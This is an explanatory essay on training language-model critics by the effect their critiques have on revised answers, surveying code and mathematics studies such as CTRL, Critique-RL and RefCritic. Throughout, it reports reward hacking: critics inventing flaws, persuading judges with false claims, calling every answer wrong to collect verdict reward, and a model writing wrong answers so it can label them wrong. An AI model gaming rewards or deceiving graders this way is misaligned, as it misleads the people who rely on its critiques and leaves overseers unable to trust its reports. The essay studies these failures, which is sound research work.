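# Training critiques by whether they move a score rather than whether they are true

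## What a critique can be rewarded for

Language models can critique work, including the work of other models. One model, the actor, drafts a program, a proof or an essay. Another, the critic, writes a critique of the draft, and the actor then revises it. Developers train critics because a written comment, unlike a score, can point to the faulty line and propose a repair. Training requires a numerical reward, so developers have to decide how to score each critique. They can reward the critic for being right about the draft, or for the critique's effects, such as a higher score for the revised answer, a change in a judge's verdict or a shift in a reader's belief. Rewarding effects is common, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. In principle, then, it could train critics to write feedback that is persuasive and false. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments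 that bear on whether it does.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) uses the following notation for the procedure. Given a task x and a draft y0, the critic writes a critique c, and the actor reads all three and writes a revision y1. A grader assigns a score S to each version, and the gain from revising is S(y1) − S(y0). The grader may be an answer key, a set of unit tests (short programs that run the code and check its output), another model, or a person. A model or person who grades is called a judge, and a judge can make mistakes and can be misled by a persuasive argument.

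### Three rewards

A truth reward gives a critic credit for correct claims about the draft. For example, in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark suite for advanced proofs, a model compares the critic's list of errors with the errors experts marked. The critic gets 1.0 for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match, and 0 if it gets the overall verdict wrong. Even under this reward, a critic that reaches the right verdict can get 0.5 while listing mostly the wrong errors.

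A critic receives a verdict reward for correctly judging whether the work is right or wrong, whatever reasons it gives. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the critic received 0.7 when its final judgement of a mathematics answer agreed with the answer key and 0 otherwise.

An effect reward depends only on what follows the critique. It may be the score of the revision, the gain S(y1) − S(y0), or the verdict of a judge who has read c. The choice between final score and gain matters when the draft was already right. *ReCrit* (2026), which discusses training models to respond to criticism, points out that a final score of 1 can mean either that the model repaired an error or that its answer was correct all along. A final score of 0 can mean either that the problem was too hard or that the model gave up a correct answer under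 criticism.

### Why developers pay for effect

The main reason to reward a critique for moving a score, rather than for being true, is that checking its claims takes a lot of work. In *EnGRICH* (2026), somebody first has to establish a fixed list of points about a pair of answers. A checker then marks each point as matched, missing or contradicted by the critique. If the point is that response B's multiplication is wrong, a critique that calls B "less detailed" doesn't count as a match.

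*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training a critic of mathematical proofs. Mathematicians scored proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team rewarded the critic for predicting the score. For a flawed proof, the critic could predict the right score, invent the flaws, and still earn full reward. So mathematicians also graded the critiques, and the team used those grades to train a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying its rating into the reward raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of the predicted scores. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Still, the critic predicted scores equally well whether it invented more flaws or fewer, which is the risk of rewarding only the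 score. An automated pipeline later reduced the expense by replacing human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

A score for the revision, however, often exists already. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who survey 58 studies of automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers*, note that such scores are cheap, need no human annotation, and have a reputation for being hard to game. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a code critic called CTRL. They found critique quality hard to evaluate directly, and describe successful revision as a "proxy task" for it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) presents judging the revision instead as an advantage, because nobody has to assess the critiques if the developer collects preferences between revisions.

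A better argument than cost is that a critique can be right and still be useless. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on critiques filtered for correct verdicts. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the trained model's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, against 51.8% for the untrained model. Yet the actor solved 15.0% of the problems after reading the trained critic's feedback and 14.5% after reading the untrained critic's. Many of the critiques gave vague suggestions or restated the problem, and others reached the right verdict through bad reasoning.

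When a critique leads to a correct revision, that may also be some evidence that the critique is true. Yang and colleagues rewarded critiques for reaching the correct yes-or-no verdict, but a guess is right half the time, so many critiques with faulty reasoning were rewarded too. Performance improved when they added a bonus that grew with the share of correct revisions. They reasoned that a critique that finds the real problem is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

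### Four critiques of one multiplication

We can test that theory on a draft that says 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. The actor split the product into 17 × 20, which is 340, and 17 × 4, which is 68, not 58. The right answer is 408. Suppose four critiques all call the draft wrong. The grader gives 1 for an answer of 408 and 0 for anything else, and the truth reward gives 1 if every claim in the critique is correct.

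| Critique | Truth reward | Verdict reward | Revised answer | Effect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 4 is 68, not 58." | 1 | 1 | 408 | 1 |
| "17 × 20 is not 340. Multiply again from the start." | 0 | 1 | 408 | 1 |
| "The answer is 408." | 1 | 1 | 408 | 1 |
| "There is an arithmetic mistake somewhere." | 1 | 1 | 398 | 0 |

The verdict reward scores all four critiques the same. The effect reward gives full credit to a spurious critique, meaning one that alleges a flaw that is absent or doesn't matter, and none to a true but vague one. It also rewards a critic for giving the actor the answer, which Tang and colleagues call answer leakage and screened out of their starting data. The truth reward, as stated, gives credit for the useless remark that there is a mistake somewhere. A stricter version that required the critic to locate the error would reward only "17 × 4 is 68".

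The false critique succeeds because the actor ignores its content and redoes the sum. An actor that followed the critique literally would change 340 to something else and get the answer wrong, and the critic would get no reward. So an effect reward does punish falsehood, but only to the extent that the actor acts on the critique's claims. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, 2023) offers evidence that actors sometimes don't. In that study, GPT-4 was asked to colour graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour, and was given criticism over several rounds. Whether the criticism was correct seemed largely irrelevant to the results. GPT-4 is long superseded, and Stechly trained no critic, but a critic trained with an actor like that would have had little incentive to be accurate.

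### How the reward changes the critic

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train a model. The model writes a response, the grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Nobody has to supply an example answer. The adjustment depends on each response's advantage, which *ExTra* (2026) defines as how much better the response is than the model's expected response to the same prompt. Training reinforces responses with a positive advantage, suppresses those with a negative one, and has little effect on the rest.

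To compute an advantage the algorithm needs an estimate of the expected score. The older approach trained a second network, typically of similar size, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper approach, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which samples several responses to one prompt and uses their average. If the rewards in the group are r1 to rG, the advantage of response i is

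A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. For a critic, the group consists of several critiques of one draft, each followed by its own revision. Kim and colleagues use four.

The four critiques of 17 × 24 can form such a group. Their effect rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The exact correction, the false one and the bare answer each get an advantage of +0.58, and the vague critique gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the false critique as strongly as the exact one, and discourages the vague critique much more strongly, even though it is true. Under the verdict reward, all four tie, so the group provides no training signal. Under the truth reward, the false critique gets −1.73 instead.

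In this formula, all the critiques in a group concern the same draft, so subtracting S(y0) from every reward lowers the mean by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewarding gain instead of the final score therefore makes no difference in this setup, though it does when a group mixes several drafts, as in *ReCrit*. Neither reward directly trains a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, and *Critique-RL* (2025) suggests this is why neither produced a satisfactory critic in its preliminary experiments.

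### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can compute, and the proxy used in training. The proxy gives many behaviours the same score, so a valid proof may score no higher than a fabricated argument. Training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce.

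Yang and colleagues trained a model only on its critiques, rewarding correct verdicts, while it also wrote the answers it criticised. The model appeared to learn to write wrong answers, which is easy, and then label every answer wrong. Its verdicts were right, but it got worse at mathematics.

Reward hacking can appear even without training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 both judge and rewrite college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, and the human scores dropped in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the history gave scores close to the human raters', so the loop itself seems to have caused the inflation. GPT-4 showed the same effect, but more mildly.

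Wang and colleagues count "unfaithful reasoning" among the hacks, but they use the word differently from Shao and colleagues, who call a critic faithful when the flaws it reports are really in the proof. Reasoning is unfaithful in Wang and colleagues' sense when the steps a model displays are not the steps that led to its answer. For example, a model could recall 408 from memory and then print a flawless long multiplication. The arithmetic would be correct, but it would not be how the model got the answer. A faithful explanation, in this second sense, reports what actually determined the model's answer. A plausible explanation is one that a reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

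### Graders that read the critique

When answers are graded against a key, an effect reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. The false critique of 17 × 24 gets the same reward as the exact one. A false critique can get a higher reward than a true one only if it can affect the score in a way that a true one can't, and that depends heavily on what the grader reads.

An answer key or a set of unit tests checks only the revision, so a false critique can earn a reward only if the actor turns it into work that passes. If a judge reads the critique too, the critic can win the verdict even when the work hasn't changed. Suppose the draft correctly answers 408, and the critic gives a confident derivation claiming that 17 × 4 is 58. The answer will still match the key unless the actor accepts the critique and changes it. But a judge who doesn't do the multiplication may reject the correct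 answer, and rewarding the critic for that rejection reinforces making false claims persuasively.

Judges sometimes reject a wrong answer without verifying that it is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined judges' reasoning in debate (where models argue against each other before a judge) and in related formats. Strong judges mostly worked the problem out for themselves, but for the weakest pairing of models, reviewers flagged between 30% and 75% of correct rejections as "lucky", meaning that the judge had not done the work that would justify them. Critics in that pairing also sometimes fabricated objections to correct answers.

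Hiding the critique from a model judge may help. In the essay experiment, the copy that saw each essay on its own stayed close to the human raters, though the rewriting model never saw that copy's scores and so couldn't optimize for them. A grader that sees only the revision can still misjudge it, so it also matters how wrong each grader can be. The studies that Gupta and Joshi collected suggest that answer keys in mathematics are too strict. Almost everything they accept is right, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often over formatting. Unit tests can be too lax. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, a program searching for loopholes found a known-incorrect patch that passed. Model judges also tend to accept too much, and one produced 33.6% false positives on a standard mathematics test.

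A grader's error rate matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger the errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, flipping the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's accuracy from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. These experiments trained question-answering models, not critics. A critic rewarded according to how the grader scores the actor's revision influences the grader only indirectly, but it can still advise the actor to write whatever the grader overrates.

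A stronger judge can reduce exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two model judges that checked answers against lists of criteria, and found about seven times as much exploitation with the weaker one. Both made a similar mix of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion.

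## Code critics rewarded when the revised program passes its tests

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of training a critic by its effect on revised answers. Its tasks were simpler than programming: summarizing a text, planning an everyday chore and sorting a list of words alphabetically. The researchers trained a small critic to help GPT-3, which was more than 200 times larger and which they left unchanged. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for how closely GPT-3's revised answer matched a reference answer, so this second stage needed no human-written critiques.

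GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its own. Misleading critiques from the imitation stage cut that to 38.9%, while critiques from the effect-trained critic raised it to 66.1%. Replacing every critique with the sentence "Improve the answer." gave 65.9%, so in a single round the critic had mostly learned to stop lowering GPT-3's accuracy. Correct critiques written for each list raised accuracy further, to 75.9%.

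On the summaries, some of the trained critiques deteriorated into general complaints, such as "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed." Akyürek and colleagues scored only the revised answers, not the critiques, reasoning that different critiques can lead to the same correct answer.

### How CTRL trains its critic

CTRL, the code critic from Xie and colleagues, is trained using unit tests and, unlike OpenAI's CriticGPT, needs no human feedback. The critic and the actor, which writes the programs, both start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, but only the critic is trained. The actor drafts a program for a competition problem. The critic then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and the actor revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

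Few of the untrained model's critiques lead to a working program, so reinforcement learning alone would have had little to reinforce. Xie and colleagues therefore began with a supervised stage. They ran each draft and turned the result into a hint:

- If the draft passed every test, the hint called it correct and recommended brief praise.
- If it failed every test, the hint recommended asking for a fresh start.
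- If it passed some, the hint gave a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- If it crashed, the hint gave the error message and the code that caused it.

The model saw a hint about how the draft had done when it wrote a critique, but it was instructed not to mention the hint. Xie and colleagues then removed the hints and trained the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and the program alone. This stage trains the critic by imitation and doesn't reward it for the effect of its critiques.

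The second stage uses GRPO, with each group made up of eight critiques of the same draft. Xie and colleagues first tried the older approach, which uses a second network, but that network's predictions were too unstable to use.

### Fixing wrong programs and sparing right ones

A critic can raise the pass rate by getting wrong programs fixed or by not getting right programs broken. Xie and colleagues describe this with two transition rates. The first, p_cc, is the chance that a correct program is still correct after revision. The second, p_cw, is the chance that a wrong program becomes correct. If a share p0 of the drafts is correct, the share after one round is

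p1 = p0 × p_cc + (1 − p0) × p_cw.

In a simulation that started with 10% of programs correct, revision with a "strong" critic kept a correct program correct with probability 0.9 and fixed an incorrect one with probability 0.3. With a "weak" critic, the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.15. One round with the strong critic raises the share of correct programs to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%, while the weak critic raises it to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 20.5%. Breaking correct programs has little effect at first because there are so few of them, but it limits what later rounds can achieve. With constant rates, the strong critic would level off at 75% and the weak one at 33%.

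The real results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, were as follows. The last two columns are shares of all programs.

| Feedback to the actor | Pass rate | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after the supervised stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after effect training | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
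| The same, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

In one round, the fully trained critic preserved about 89% of the correct programs, close to the simulated strong critic's rate. But the actor fixed only about 5% of the wrong ones, far fewer than it would with even the weak critic. Effect training raised the pass rate by 3.4 points over the supervised stage. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer correct programs, and much of RL4F's benefit likewise came from reduced harm.

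CTRL's result is still respectable, because its critic reached 11.76% without seeing the test results, the same score as an untrained critic that could see them.

### Whether the critiques became truer

Xie and colleagues measured pass rates, verdicts, running times and how much the code changed. They did not check the claims in the critiques, so their results don't show whether effect training made those claims more or less true. The closest evidence is the accuracy of the verdicts, which they report as F1 scores. For passing programs, F1 combines the share of "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct programs that the critic recognises. A perfect score is 100, and macro F1 averages the scores for passing and failing programs.

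| Critic | F1, failing programs | F1, passing programs | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.21 | 34.16 | 61.19 |
| After the supervised stage | 95.54 | 41.26 | 68.55 |
| After effect training | 93.19 | 45.02 | 69.10 |

The paper labels the two middle columns the other way round, which looks like a mistake. If 79 of 1,000 drafts pass, a score of 93 on the passing ones allows only about a dozen wrong verdicts in total, so the score on the failing drafts would have to be above 99, not 45.

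The supervised stage, in which the critic learned from critiques based on test results, accounted for 7.36 of the 7.91 points that macro F1 gained, and effect training added the other 0.55. Effect training also made the critic better at recognising correct programs and slightly worse at recognising faulty ones. That fits the drop in broken programs, though a score of 45 is still poor.

CTRL's critic improved the results of GPT-4o, a stronger model that played no part in its training. On CodeContests, it raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five, while five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left the rate at 20.61%. This is some indirect evidence that the critic had not merely found wordings that happen to work on Qwen2.5-Coder.

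The transfer was uneven, however. On LiveCodeBench, which uses more recent problems, GPT-4o scored 33.39% after one round with the trained critic and 35.36% with the untrained one. General advice might also transfer as well as an accurate diagnosis. Qwen2.5-Coder's revisions kept less of the original code after CTRL's critiques than after its own (an average similarity of 0.31 against 0.48). This could mean that the critic found deeper faults or that it often prompted a rewrite.

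### What passing the tests leaves unchecked

Unit tests limit deception because they check only the revised program. A critic that invents a bug in a correct program risks losing reward, because an actor that follows the false critique may break the program. This probably explains much of the fall in broken programs from 3.03% to 0.85%.

The tests don't penalise a false reason that comes with useful advice, though. One of CTRL's sample critiques concerns a program that counts the stretches of a binary string with at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program adds the two counts, so it double-counts stretches that satisfy both conditions. The critique identifies this error but also falsely claims that the program doesn't consider every stretch. It then recommends checking every stretch one by one, which should work. If the actor takes that advice, the critic gets full reward despite the false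 claim.

The actor may often not need a reason to fix its program. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 53.1% of faulty programs after minimal feedback, 57.9% after seeing test results, and 62.9% after detailed advice from a model that had the correct solution. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave models up to ten attempts at competition problems. Retrying without feedback raised the success rate by 17.8 points, the models' own feedback raised it by 23.8, and feedback from the best available model raised it by 35.1. Good feedback clearly helped, but retrying without any produced about half the largest gain.

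GRPO partly corrects for this because all eight revisions in a group get the benefit of a second attempt, so an empty critique has no systematic advantage over an informative one. With a reward of 0 or 1, though, an empty critique can still get a reward of 1 by luck, and so can a false critique that the actor ignores.

CTRL's reward also leaves room for critiques that give away the answer, although the prompt forbids direct solutions. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) creates a similar incentive by rewarding review comments that another model can implement more easily. A comment that dictates the fix may teach the programmer nothing, though it isn't deceptive. *DPO-F+* (2025), which trained code feedback on developers' preferences rather than on its effect, lists among its failures some feedback that gave the change to make without explaining why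 the original code failed.

Finally, the tests are sometimes wrong. CTRL's training problems come from a collection called TACO. *CodeHacker* (2026) found that TACO's tests catch about 84% of incorrect programs and CodeContests' tests catch about 76%. Tests can also reject correct programs. In an example from *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a program prints the result of a division well within the permitted error, but TACO fails it because it compares the output as text. *CodeContests+* (2025) found that CodeContests also contains many faulty tests and can't properly grade problems with several valid answers. Xie and colleagues removed malformed tests before training, but that doesn't add the tests that are missing.

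CTRL's critic wasn't shown the tests, so exploiting a particular gap in them would have been hard. It could still have learned general habits that produce flawed programs that still pass the tests. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of programs revised using its critiques exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.54% of first drafts and 8.93% of programs revised using GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions. The training tests may instead have been too small to expose slow programs, so that advice like checking every stretch one by one was rewarded. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

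### Critics that must produce evidence

The training of some later code critics doesn't depend on the revision at all. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics to guide coding agents, which work through a software task over many steps. They chose not to select training critiques by whether the agent succeeded, reasoning that success depends more on the agent than on the critic. Cupiał and colleagues offer support for that view. In their results, the choice of model receiving the feedback explained at least 77% of the variation in improvement, while the choice of model giving it explained at most about 12%.

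Gandhi and colleagues instead had a model judge pick the best and worst critiques by correctness and clarity, and told the critic not to write the code itself. With this critic, all six agents they tried solved more real software problems, by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. So a critic can improve results substantially without being rewarded for the improvement. But the judge picks critiques by reading them, so it could pick a false one that sounds convincing.

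Another option is to reward the critic's verdicts. *SWE-Critix* (2026) gives a critic +1 for correctly predicting whether an agent's work will pass the tests and −1 otherwise, and *Critique-Coder* (2025) also rewards verdicts on code. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) lets a critic's feedback influence the coder only when the critic's pass-or-fail prediction agrees with the test results. Feedback with a correct verdict but wrong reasons can still pass this filter.

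Verdict rewards can also be easy to game. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on programs, 85% of which were faulty, so it could earn most of the reward by calling every program faulty. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. It also nearly stopped running its own tests, dropping from 4.9 tool calls per attempt to less than one.

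To show that a program is faulty, the final critic from Deng and colleagues, ARBITER, has to supply an input on which the program fails, and an external judge checks it against a reference solution. Out of a maximum reward of about 1, an input that breaks the program earns 0.75, while merely calling a faulty program wrong earns 0.05. In effect, this rewards the truth of a single claim, that the program fails on this input. ARBITER can also find faults that the official tests miss, and Deng and colleagues describe two programs that passed those tests but failed on its inputs. No single input can prove a program correct, so the critic gets full reward for accepting a correct program without evidence, which means it can still guess. Training raised the share of faulty programs it could break from 40.61% to 62.67%.

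ARBITER also writes a diagnosis, which is not rewarded for being correct. Unlike with CTRL, people checked these claims. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 diagnoses, and Deng and colleagues compared their labels with the inputs the critic had supplied. The input broke the program in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was correct and 10.3% where it was wrong or empty. Requiring a working input filters out most bad diagnoses, but some still earn nearly the full reward. The diagnosis also helped the actor. On the hardest problems, with one submission allowed, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 32.8 points out of 100 when given ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis, and 26.3 when given the verdict and the code that generates the failing input.

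## Mathematics critics that misjudge answers when only the revision counts

Effect training left CTRL's critic better at recognising working programs and slightly worse at recognising faulty ones. *Critique-RL* found a similar trade-off in mathematics. Its experiments make the cause easier to see, because the researchers tried several effect rewards and tracked the critic's verdicts throughout. The critic still misjudged answers even though the grader was an answer key, which no critic can persuade.

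The preliminary runs used GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained an actor to solve problems and to follow critiques faithfully, and then left it unchanged. The critic learned first from example critiques that had led to correct revisions, and then from one of three rewards:

- The revision reward is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise. CTRL's critic had the same kind of reward.
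- The gain reward is the change in correctness: 1 for a fix, −1 for breaking a right answer, and 0 if nothing changed.
- The repair reward is 1.0 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

The revision and gain rewards made the critic too conservative, so the actor turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but got little better at fixing wrong answers. The repair reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right drafts or wrong drafts, and worse at judging the other kind. None of these rewards directly trains the critic's judgement, but that alone doesn't explain why the first two made it too conservative and the third made it too aggressive.

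### Two of the rewards are nearly the same

It's no surprise that the revision and gain rewards had similar results. They differ only by S(y0), which cancels out of GRPO's advantages when a group shares one draft. It also cancels on average in training that doesn't use such groups. Write π(c) for the probability that the critic writes critique c, and ∇ log π(c) for the change in parameters that makes c more likely. The expected training update under the gain reward is

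E[(S(y1) − S(y0)) ∇ log π(c)] = E[S(y1) ∇ log π(c)] − S(y0) E[∇ log π(c)].

The probabilities of all possible critiques add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and E[∇ log π(c)] is zero. The last term is therefore zero too, although subtracting the draft's score can still make individual updates more or less noisy.

In a later experiment, the researchers replaced the revision reward in their final method with the gain reward. Accuracy after revision fell from 48.6% to 48.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA, a multiple-choice test. They suggest that the revision reward does better because it matches what the test measures. The algebra makes that explanation unlikely. AQuA's test also has only 254 questions, so the drop there amounts to seven answers.

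### When a false verdict pays

A simple model shows how these rewards can favour false verdicts. Its rates are invented, and it is not a result from the paper. Suppose the critic can either endorse a draft, which the actor then keeps, or call it wrong and urge a change. Let q be the probability the critic assigns to the draft being wrong, a the chance that urging a change fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one.

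Under the revision reward, endorsing the draft earns 1 − q on average. Urging change earns qa + (1 − q)(1 − b). Urging change is therefore better when qa > (1 − q)b, which means

q > b / (a + b).

The repair reward pays only 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, so breaking one costs the critic less. Urging change is then better when

q > 0.2b / (a + 0.2b).

A truthful critic would call the draft wrong when q is above 50%.

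| Actor | Switching point, revision or gain reward | Switching point, repair reward |
|---|---|---|
| Better at revising: a = 0.3, b = 0.2 | 40% | 12% |
| Worse at revising: a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | 75% | 38% |

With the worse actor and the revision reward, a critic judging a draft that is 60% likely to be wrong earns 0.40 on average by endorsing it and 0.34 by urging a change, so it does better to call a probably wrong answer right. With the better actor and the repair reward, a critic judging a draft that is only 20% likely to be wrong earns 0.16 by endorsing it and 0.19 by condemning it. In both cases the verdict works as an instruction to the actor, and which verdict earns more depends on how well the actor revises. The revision reward favours truthful verdicts only when a happens to equal b.

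The model also fits the pattern in the preliminary runs. The 3B actor got 66% of GSM8K's test questions right without a critic, so a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would put q at 34% for every draft. With the better actor's rates, it would endorse every draft under the revision reward, where the switching point is 40%, and condemn every draft under the repair reward, where it is 12%. These are exaggerated versions of the conservative and aggressive critics. But the paper doesn't report a and b separately from the critic's verdicts, so this mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed.

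An uninformed critic would endorse everything under a verdict reward too, since 34% is below 50%. But it would gain more from learning to tell right drafts from wrong ones than it would under a revision reward. Calling a wrong answer wrong instead of right raises the verdict reward by 1, but raises the revision reward by only a, or 0.3 on average. The revision reward also depends on chance in the actor's revision, so it is a weaker and noisier signal for learning to tell drafts apart.

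Training the actor changes these incentives. *ReCrit* trained models to respond to scripted criticism that was hostile, neutral or supportive. Its reward was 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for giving up a right answer. Rewarding a 9-billion-parameter model only for its final answer raised the share of questions where it fixed a wrong answer from 2.78% to 3.89%, but also raised the share where it gave up a right answer from 2.68% to 3.72%, so the two effects nearly cancelled. With an early version of *ReCrit*'s reward, before the researchers tuned its weights, the model fixed wrong answers on 7.54% of questions and gave up right ones on 3.33%.

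An actor that resists bad criticism is better, but in the illustrative model it also means the critic loses less reward for false alarms. If b falls to 0.05 while a stays at 0.3, the critic earns more revision reward by condemning any draft that is more than 14% likely to be wrong.

### Verdicts first, then revisions

*Critique-RL* addresses this problem in two stages. In stage one, the critic receives only a verdict reward of 1 or 0. Stage two adds the revision reward, keeps the verdict reward multiplied by a weight β, and penalises the critic for drifting too far from its stage-one behaviour.

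In the illustrative model, keeping the verdict reward moves the switching point to (b + β) / (a + b + 2β), which approaches 50% as β grows. With the worse actor, the switching point falls from 75% to 62.5% if β is 0.2, and to 54.5% if β is 0.9. The paper gives β as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so it is unclear how much weight the verdict reward had in the main experiments.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were as follows. Each cell gives the actor's accuracy after revision, then the accuracy of the critic's verdicts, in percent.

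| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 / – | 75.66 / – | 63.39 / – |
| Imitation only | 51.84 / 67.59 | 78.77 / 79.42 | 59.45 / 68.67 |
| CTRL's method | 53.86 / 71.42 | 81.35 / 83.44 | 64.96 / 71.66 |
| Two-stage method | 58.40 / 85.20 | 87.72 / 90.43 | 65.75 / 78.09 |

The paper's headline results are average gains over using no critic of 9.02 percentage points on these tests and 5.70 on two others that the training data didn't cover. The gain over CTRL's method better measures what the verdict reward added, and it is smaller, at 3.9 points on the three tests in the table and about 2.5 on the other two.

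CTRL's method also produced verdicts that were 3 to 4 points more accurate than those from imitation alone. So rewarding only the revision can teach a critic some judgement, though far less than rewarding verdicts did. With the 3B model, the improvement was 2.8 points on MATH and less than half a point on the other two tests.

The best evidence that an effect reward can damage verdicts comes from the 3B ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the method. After stage one, the critic's verdicts were right on 78.7% of MATH and 68.2% of AQuA. When stage two used the revision reward without the verdict reward or the drift penalty, those figures fell to 77.7% and 61.6%. With both included, they rose to 82.8% and 69.9%. The choice of effect reward also mattered much less then, and even the repair reward, which had earlier made the critic aggressive, gave 82.0% on MATH.

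Skipping stage two still lowered accuracy after revision on MATH from 48.6% to 45.9%. In one of the paper's examples, the stage-one critic detected an error but gave poor advice, and the actor's revision was wrong. Verdict training may have improved the advice too. When the researchers supplied the correct verdicts from the answer key, so that critics only had to give useful feedback, the two-stage critic still led to better revisions than the other critics did.

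The bias towards endorsement was more extreme on harder questions. On TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, a 72-billion-parameter actor answered 21.4% of questions correctly. The critic trained by CTRL's method gave the right verdict 21.1% of the time, about what it would score by endorsing nearly every answer. The imitation-trained critic scored 23.0%, so effect training neither created the bias nor removed it. The two-stage critic scored 46.6%, which is much better but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

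The researchers also had GPT-4o check 600 critiques from the two-stage critic that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, comparing them against reference solutions. GPT-4o found the verdict correct in 96.2% and rated 93.3% as high quality. About 23 of the critiques therefore misjudged a draft that the actor went on to fix, and a reward based only on revision would have given them full credit. The sample contains only successes, however, and the paper gives no matching figures for a critic trained without verdict rewards.

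### Paying for repairs only after a true verdict

Tang and colleagues combined the two kinds of reward differently. Their critic, RefCritic, gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If the draft is wrong and the critic says so, it also gets λ times the share of eight revisions that are correct. A critic that gives a false verdict can't earn this bonus, even if its advice is useful.

In the illustrative model, this critic should call a draft wrong when q exceeds 1 / (2 + λa). With λ set to 1, as in the training, the threshold is between 1/3 and 1/2 for any actor, and about 0.43 when a is 0.3. The effect reward can still bias the critic towards finding fault, but only mildly.

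Tang and colleagues trained with the verdict reward alone for 600 steps and then with the bonus for another 300. On the 2025 competition problems, the Qwen2.5-14B actor's accuracy rose from 14.4% unaided to 18.5% after the verdict-only steps and 21.2% at the end. Another 300 steps of verdict-only training would have given 19.6%, so the bonus added 1.6 points. With a stronger reasoning model, the bonus raised accuracy on those problems from 55.1% to 56.3% but lowered it very slightly on the other two tests. Most of the benefit came from the verdict reward, even though imitating critiques filtered for correct verdicts had barely helped the actor.

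RefCritic also became better at locating errors. ProcessBench scores critics from 0 to 100 on how well they find the step where a solution goes wrong. RefCritic averaged 68.0, against 49.7 for the untrained model, although neither of its rewards checked which step it identified as wrong. This is some evidence that its critiques became truer. The comparison covers the whole training process, including imitation of a larger model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

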